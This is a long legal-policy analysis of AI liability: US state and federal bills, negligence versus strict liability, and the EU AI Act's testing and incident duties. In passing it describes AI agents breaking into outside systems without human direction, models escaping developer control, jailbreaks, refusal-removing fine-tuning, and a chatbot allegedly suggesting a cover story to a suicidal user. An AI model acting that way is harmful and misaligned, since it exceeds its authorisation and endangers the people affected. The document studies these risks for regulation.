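Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he was concerned about which models the bill covered, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it isn't an argument against requiring reasonable care.

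### Disclosure: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish what they do about risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the one based on training costs. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved.

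A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or it escapes its developer's or user's control. The attack on the power grid might not qualify, despite the $2 billion in damage, because a hacker who directed the model step by step would have been supervising it. SB 1047 would have covered the same attack even if the model had only supplied precise instructions.

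Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A jailbreak alone is not a reportable incident. If a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

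Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

The deeper weakness of SB 53 is that a developer mostly writes its own standard, so one that promises little in its framework has little to violate. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The frameworks may have more effect in lawsuits than under SB 53 itself. A plaintiff can argue that a company was careless because it ignored its own published precautions or its competitors had published better ones.

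New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Harm caused by another person would have been attributed to the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented it. This test is sensible for the power grid case because it depends on what the developer could foresee and do, whether or not the hacker was also guilty.

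Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and drops the ban on risky releases. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

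### Intent: the Texas law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. The attorney general could not use this rule against the developer in the power grid case, however weak its safeguards were, because the developer did not aim to encourage an attack.

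Intent would be just as hard to prove in a case over a teenager's suicide. Evidence that a company knew the risk or rushed its testing would not be enough. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm makes it harder for the company to claim surprise in *Raine*, but the ban would help OpenAI under Texas law because it suggests that the company wanted to prevent self-harm.

The law also protects a company from liability if someone else uses its system in a way the law prohibits. Since the state would already have to prove that the company had a forbidden aim, the clause mainly saves the company from having to argue about its intentions. Another provision covers systems developed with the sole intent of producing child abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. It applies to a dedicated undressing app but not to Grok, which does many other things.

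Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Each violation that a company can't fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, so the act doesn't change most disputes over chatbots.

The Texas law includes a defence worth copying. It applies when a company discovers a violation through its own red-teaming, or through an internal review while it substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This gives companies a reason to look for violations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI's position is worse because its staff looked at the conversations.

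### Defect: the AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over harm the systems cause. Companies could no longer argue, as OpenAI has in California, that a chatbot is a service and therefore outside product law. Courts would also not have to separate an app's design from its ideas just to decide whether product law applied, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*.

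Much of the bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability, though people often describe it as strict liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that leads to harm. For a defective design, the plaintiff would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The owners of the power grid would look for a competitor whose model refused the hacker's requests, and the developer would reply that no available safeguard could have stopped the attack. The parties would have had much the same argument under SB 1047, but under this bill the victims would bring the case themselves and the harm could be of any size.

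The bill also covers businesses that build on someone else's model. A deployer that substantially changes a system, or intentionally misuses it, could be liable as if it were the developer. States could keep laws with stronger protections.

### Shields for developers

Other legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give a developer immunity from civil suits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses its system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's specifications and known limits, keep them up to date, and give professionals clear documentation. A developer that acted recklessly or dishonestly would lose the immunity.

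This makes some sense, because a doctor can check a chatbot's suggestion, has a professional duty to do so, and carries insurance. American courts already let drug makers meet their duty to warn patients of a prescription drug's risks by warning the doctor. But a teenager alone with ChatGPT has no such expert to check its answers, and the RISE Act would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit by a family like the Raines.

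Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would shield a frontier developer from liability for a critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer that had merely been careless would owe nothing after the attack on the power grid, but would be fully exposed to liability if the same carelessness had led to a single death. The bill would remove the legal pressure to prevent harm where the harm is worst, even if, as a defender could say, no insurer will cover a billion-dollar catastrophe. In exchange, the public would get reports that California already makes large developers publish.

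### The Senate proposal on hacking agents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside systems. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on who should be liable. Reports differ on whether Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced their bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that they had, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. LaCasse wrote on October 2 that they planned to, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

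The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent under that law, which is difficult when an AI agent breaks in without a human telling it to. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley wants companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

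A more detailed summary in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, suggests a lower bar for holding developers liable. By this account, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. Both would face criminal and civil liability, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

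Almost any leading developer should know that its agents can hack, so its liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That standard is familiar in civil suits but unusually low for a crime, particularly one for which Murphy said executives might go to prison. Congress could instead keep reasonable care as the standard for damages and require recklessness for criminal charges.

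Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, would let people harmed by an agent's cyberattack sue under the hacking law. He recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, meaning a company pays even if it was careful. Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel mostly warned against falling behind China.

The bill covers hacking and would not help a family whose child died after talking to a chatbot. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a broader bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Such a law would matter most to people who never used the AI system and never agreed to its terms. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for catastrophic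 risks on the same day.

### Florida's proposal on chatbots and crime

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a state law that would hold companies liable when their chatbots play a role in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that companies would face heavy fines, payments to victims and outside supervision of their compliance. Speaking about ChatGPT's role in the Florida State University shooting, Uthmeier said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder", according to De Vynck.

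MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, uses a similar comparison to propose a general rule that a company should be liable when its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. The company should also have the same free speech defences as a human.

The comparison works best for careless advice, which a court can judge without asking what the adviser was thinking. It works badly for murder, which requires a guilty state of mind, because a model's answer doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI had one. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the gunman widely available factual answers and did not encourage him. A shop assistant who truthfully told the same man when the campus was busiest would not be guilty of murder either. The law can avoid this problem by basing fines and payments to victims on how careful the company was, so the word "participate"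 needs a careful definition.

### Will Congress override the states?

Companies would prefer one national rule to dozens of state ones, but Congress has so far been unwilling to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal state law, so SB 53 and the companion chatbot laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

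In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such a law would give companies much of what they argue for in court. It might end Florida's proposal and perhaps a state's case over the shooting. It would have less effect on cases like *Raine*, where the user did not commit a crime against anyone. Senators Murphy and Brian Schatz and four other Democratic senators have instead introduced a bill to reverse Trump's order, and five House Democrats have introduced a companion bill, according to Murphy's office.

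Senators of both parties were negotiating a compromise in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that they might introduce a bill within a week. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give the federal courts a role. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. At the start of October, LaCasse still called a national AI law "theoretical".

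A federal duty of care would revive the central idea of SB 1047 and add the power to stop a release. How much victims would lose in exchange depends on which laws Congress overrides as state AI laws. SB 53 and Adam's Law clearly qualify, but the negligence law that the Raines rely on is centuries older than chatbots and applies to everyone. If Congress overrode that too without creating a federal right to sue, a regulator could punish a careless company, but the injured family would get no compensation.

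### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under this principle, responsibility for a chatbot's harmful output can fall on different parties. When a plain request was enough to make Grok undress a stranger in an image, the company could have prevented thousands of injuries with one change. In other cases, the party who could most easily have avoided the harm is a deployer that switched off a model's filters, or an expert who worked for hours to break a strong safeguard.

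Developers and users also know different things. David Sacks is right that a developer can't know what each user is planning. But Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, told De Vynck that the people who best understand the technology's risks work inside the companies. Users know their own purposes but usually don't know how the model might fail. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson therefore proposes that users be liable for intentional or reckless misuse of AI, but not for careless use. In one of his examples, an elderly blogger innocently publishes a libel that an AI system invented. Pearson expects companies to filter out careless uses if users are not liable for them.

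That would protect the blogger but not the person the blog libelled, who would get no compensation if the developer had also been careful. Calabresi's principle does not solve this problem, because sometimes no party could have avoided the harm at a reasonable cost. In those cases, the choice between negligence and strict liability decides who pays.

### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the foundation for AI cases. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, although teaching programming is useful and the model did it properly.

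His main argument is that if a company must pay for all the harm its answers contribute to but can charge for only a fraction of their benefit, it may withhold answers that do far more good than harm. For example, a chatbot may save a user an expensive visit to a specialist, but the company collects only a small subscription fee.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $5 million a year in total, of which the company keeps $500,000. Some users misuse the information, causing $1 million in harm a year. A filter that costs $200,000 would prevent $600,000 of that harm.

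| Company's choice | Benefit to society after harm and costs | Company's result under negligence | Company's result under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without the filter | $4 million | $100,000 loss | $500,000 loss |
| Answer with the filter | $4.4 million | $300,000 gain | $100,000 loss |
| Refuse to answer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A court would find the company negligent if it didn't install the filter, because the filter costs less than the harm it prevents, and would make the company pay for the $600,000 of harm it could have avoided. Under negligence, the company therefore installs the filter and keeps answering, which is the best result for society. Under strict liability, the company's best option is to refuse to answer, which deprives everybody of the answers.

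The example assumes a court knows about every worthwhile precaution. Suppose the company's engineers could also develop a better safeguard for $100,000 that would prevent another $300,000 of harm, but no outsider knows this is possible. Under negligence, the company has no financial reason to develop it, because no plaintiff could prove that it should have. Under strict liability, the company saves $300,000 by spending $100,000, which turns its loss into a gain of $100,000. It therefore keeps answering, and the benefit to society rises to $4.6 million.

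This is why Weil prefers that developers bear the risk. "If they do, they'll have all the incentives they need to reduce risk," he told De Vynck. Negligence works well for known precautions, such as the defences that competitors already use against common jailbreaks, but less well when a company would have to discover the precaution first, as it often must with a technology this new.

Weil and the economist Steven Shavell also have an answer to the problem of unpaid benefits, which is to keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generous general subsidy wouldn't change whether a company answers a particular question, because a company that has already received its grant still saves money by refusing the question about medicine. The subsidy would have to reward individual kinds of answers, and he doubts any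 government could run such a scheme. His reply is convincing for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, but less so for a single-purpose system, such as one that diagnoses rare diseases.

A narrower version of strict liability would cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan objects that the line is hard to draw. Running a cyberattack on a power grid is clearly dangerous, but finding flaws in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how much risk a release creates and how good the reasons for it are, which negligence courts already consider. But legislatures routinely draw rough lines for dangerous activities. Ohm's version avoids drawing this line by basing liability on the injury instead of the model's abilities, although it would still hold a careful developer liable for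 a determined hacker's crime.

Ramakrishnan accepts that ordinary negligence law rarely covers purely emotional or financial harm, so a child who suffers severe distress from a model's sexualised conversation might have no claim. He would extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something the law would treat as a serious wrong if a person did it. A plaintiff may also struggle to find out what a developer did wrong in a complicated training process. When a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone.

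He contrasts that case with a user who truthfully says he is a lawyer researching AI liability, discusses how a model might answer a depressed person, and later uses what he learned to kill himself. Here the model has not obviously malfunctioned, so a jury would need other evidence. Adam Raine's case, in which he claimed to be building a character, falls between the two. ChatGPT had allegedly suggested that excuse itself after months of messages about suicide, so a jury could reasonably treat its answer as a malfunction. For harmful conversations, Ramakrishnan's version of negligence seems better than strict liability because it spares families much of the burden of proof without making companies pay whenever somebody misuses an honest answer.

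### When nobody can pay

Under negligence, if the company was careful and the user is dead or penniless, the victim bears the whole loss. Strict liability would spread that loss across the company's customers through higher prices. This is a good reason to prefer strict liability if compensating victims matters more than changing companies' behaviour. A public fund could also compensate victims without discouraging useful answers, but taxpayers or the industry would have to finance it.

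The company may also be unable to pay. Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so spending up to that amount to eliminate the risk would benefit society. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than that, even if the law would make it pay for all the harm.

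A company can't pay damages beyond what it has, whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, though insurers may refuse to cover such a rare and enormous loss. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller incidents that show a developer risked a much larger one, so that the developer pays while it is still solvent. Without such measures, someone has to check the developer's precautions before the model is released.

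### Speech, competition and open-weight models

A negligence standard reduces the pressure on companies to refuse too many questions but doesn't eliminate it, since juries make mistakes and even a winning defendant has to pay its lawyers. Ramakrishnan notes that judges can dismiss weak cases early by ruling that the company owed no duty or clearly acted reasonably. A rule about malfunctions would also help if courts apply it to a model that urges a user to commit suicide but not to one that merely discusses suicide.

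The lobbyists' argument that strict liability would hold American companies back in the race with China is weaker than it sounds, because a Chinese company that sells a chatbot to Americans could face the same lawsuits, although American plaintiffs may have trouble collecting from it. The effect on competition within the United States is a greater concern, because start-ups can't afford the years of litigation and the large safety team that OpenAI can. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties for this reason, but a start-up's model can injure people just as badly. A duty of reasonable care can take a company's resources into account to some extent, as long as it doesn't excuse a company for leaving out safeguards that cost almost nothing.

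Open-weight models are the hardest case. Strict liability for everything strangers do with downloaded copies would probably end most releases by American companies. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts this argument, according to 葉. Ramakrishnan thinks that once many models can carry out serious cyberattacks, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers. A court applying a negligence standard could weigh that benefit, but it should also ask whether the developer tested how easily others could remove the safeguards, as SB 1047 would have required.

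Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough under any of these rules. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it, so the threat of liability discourages research that everyone else depends on. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

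## The EU AI Act: testing general-purpose models against manipulation before harm occurs

Ramakrishnan wants someone outside the company to check a developer's precautions before anyone is hurt. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives that job to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test their models by attacking them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. As with X's duties under the Digital Services Act, a company can break these rules before any user has misused its product. But the testing rules concern large-scale dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and do not cover most of the harms in the American lawsuits.

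### Who owes what

The Act distinguishes models from the systems that companies build with them. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

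Suppose an American developer trains a model, a German software firm builds a customer-service chatbot on it, and a travel agency puts the chatbot on its website. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the agency is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. (Americans would often call the software firm the deployer.) The traveller using the chatbot has no duties under the Act, because it excludes personal, non-professional use. For the same reason, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home does not violate the Act, though they may break other laws.

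According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must give the software firm enough information to understand what the model can do and where it fails. California's SB 243 seems to have no such rule. The developer must also keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. If it withholds the information the software firm needs, the firm can complain to the AI Office.

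For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the system, so it has both sets of duties. A developer can avoid these duties only by clearly ruling out any use of its model in the EU. If a business still sells a product built on the model there, it becomes the model's provider.

### The largest models

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add smaller models with a comparable impact, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. This training threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53.

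A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, but not that safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission still counts a model with safeguards as risky, which makes sense when testers keep getting past them.

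artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, the legal term for red-teaming. It must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. And it must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

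### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 fits on a page and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns it into ten commitments that companies can sign. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and what it will do at each level of danger. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year. It then identifies the systemic risks of the particular model and develops scenarios for each risk.

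The company then analyses them by running tests, such as red-teaming and experiments on how much the model helps someone attempt something dangerous, and by estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The analysis continues after release, when the company must monitor how people use the model, for example by searching public forums for patterns of misuse or collecting information about users who break the company's rules. It generally must also give independent testers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing that version with the public one shows how much of the model's safety depends on safeguards that somebody might defeat. The company may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

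Under the fourth commitment, the company must set measurable levels of risk in advance, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company must add protection and assess the model again, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall it.

Under the fifth, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code names two kinds of pressure, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which an attacker can do to remove its refusals. The company must also take into account how it releases the model, for instance whether it publishes the weights.

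The Code doesn't specify how much time or money an attacker must need to break a safeguard, but it does say that companies will often have to match at least the state of the art. The AI Office could therefore compare a model with its competitors, much as a court would in a negligence case. FAR.AI's cost estimates would suit such a comparison, and the low estimate for Grok is hard to reconcile with the Code's safety chapter, which xAI signed.

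The sixth commitment covers protection against theft. Under the seventh, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. If the office agrees, a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

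The eighth requires the company to make particular people responsible for risk and give them enough staff, money and computing power. The ninth sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the tenth covers record-keeping and, where necessary, published summaries.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
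| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The company must also look for incidents in police and media reports, so it can't easily claim ignorance. Its full report must analyse the root cause, including the user's inputs and any safeguard that somebody bypassed, so it has to explain a successful jailbreak. Under the Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to look for incidents.

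The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and show by other means that they do, and they can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission may reduce a signatory's fine because of what it has done under the Code.

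### Which harms count as systemic

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the main examples of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Code requires every signatory to assess the first four. Threats to fundamental rights belong to a broader group of risks that a company must consider but might not identify in its model.

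The AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products that companies build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights.

The attack on a power grid meets this definition, at least if a weaker model couldn't have helped the hacker as much. Adam Raine's death probably doesn't, because it devastated one family and a much smaller model could have given him the same answers. The false embezzlement story about Mark Walters fails for the same two reasons. Grok's images are a closer case, since millions of them spread and they violated people's rights, but cheap undressing apps can make similar pictures without an advanced model.

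In the Code, "harmful manipulation" means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, which leaves out a chatbot that draws a lonely teenager into dependence. Someone could still argue that a safeguard that weakens in long conversations with hundreds of millions of people endangers public health, and the Code's appendix mentions public mental health as an example of a risk to consider. But the company makes the initial assessment, and it can answer that the weakness isn't specific to advanced models.

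The incident rules are broader, because a single death is enough to trigger them. The Commission's guidelines apply them to any malfunction or incident that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI might therefore have to report a suicide like Adam's within ten days, although the Act may never have required it to test the model for that danger. Many such reports about one model would give the AI Office evidence that the problem is widespread.

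### When somebody else alters the model

Many European firms adapt existing models rather than train their own from scratch. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that small modifications shouldn't burden these firms with all of a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, a business becomes the provider of the altered model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers it an indication of such a change if the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

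If the business can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 2 × 10^25. Three firms then download the model and alter it.

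| What the firm does | Operations used | Provider if it knows the original figure? | Provider if it can't know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the refusals | 10^20 | No | No |
| Adds a very large body of medical text | 5 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Retrains the model thoroughly | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

Oddly, the medical firm has more duties if it knows less. The firm that thoroughly retrained its model must notify the Commission and take on all the duties under Article 55. The firm that removed the refusals did the most obvious damage to safety, but it used only one 200,000th of the computing power that would make it a provider.

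California's SB 1047 had a similar gap, although its threshold was fixed and the Commission's grows with the original model. Neither threshold measures danger.

The Commission treats anyone who heavily retrains a model as a provider, partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of so much new training. But the developer can foresee that others will remove the model's refusals, and under the Code it should prepare for fine-tuning attacks. The Commission's reasoning therefore suggests that, for alterations that take little compute, the original developer stays responsible for making its safeguards hard enough to remove, or for deciding that the model is too dangerous to publish.

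Parts of the Act still apply to the firm that removed the refusals. If it offers the result as a chatbot, it is the provider of a system, so it must comply with the Act's bans and tell users that they are talking to an AI. The Commission could also try to treat it as the model's provider, because the one-third test is only an indication and the alteration may have raised the systemic risk considerably. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

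Some customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers and never receive the weights. The Commission thinks control over the weights may be important in deciding who altered the model. On that view, a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may have to count its customers' changes as its own.

### What open-source developers are excused from

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't need a representative there. All of these developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material.

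The conditions are strict. Anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it, limit it to research or require a separate licence from businesses with many users. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Those models therefore don't seem to qualify, although people often call them open-source.

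An open-source licence does not exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk from any of the Act's duties. This is reasonable, because publishing the weights makes the model easier to inspect but no safer. However, the developer can only partly carry out these duties once the weights are public, because it can't monitor downloaded copies. The Code's example of a cautious approach is to keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually.

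### Foreseeable misuse, in a different part of the Act

The AI Act defines foreseeable misuse as using an AI system in a way that doesn't match its intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Adam's claim that he was building a character would be a good example, and text that a stranger plants on a web page for a chatbot to read might be another.

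But the Act uses this definition in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who can get a loan. Their providers must consider and reduce the risks from both proper use and foreseeable misuse, and warn deployers about them. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people confide in it. A deployer can make it high-risk, for instance by using it to choose whom to hire, and then takes on the provider's duties.

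Even these rules aren't in force yet. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The European Commission justified the amendments by citing problems that companies and others had raised about putting the Act into practice. The delay affects the EU's clearest rule on foreseeable misuse, which won't cover most chatbot conversations even once it applies.

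### Chatbots that manipulate their users

The Act's bans, which concern manipulation by an AI system rather than of one, are more relevant to cases like *Garcia*. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited offering or using an AI system that applies subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way.

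Harm to one person can be enough to breach either ban, even without a danger to society as a whole. Both bans also apply if a system distorts someone's behaviour without that being its objective. A company that gave a 14-year-old a romantic chatbot that insisted it was human could have a serious problem under the ban on exploiting age, even if it only wanted him to enjoy the app.

The ban on manipulative techniques is harder to apply to a chatbot that merely fails to refuse. OpenAI would argue that a weakening safeguard is a malfunction, not a manipulative technique. The Raines also allege that OpenAI told the model never to quit a conversation, in order to keep users engaged. If so, that instruction would come closer to breaking the ban than the model's answers about suicide methods, but a regulator would still have to show that it distorted the user's behaviour. A company that breaks the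 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Since August 2, 2026, providers must also build chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice therefore doesn't depend on the deployer adding it. The fine for violations is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

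### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

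Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include GPT-4o, the model Adam used, so anyone investigating its testing would have to consider this transition rule before the question of systemic risk.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, 2026, with additional ones for models with systemic risk. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that there were more than 30 recipients, but gives the date as September 1.

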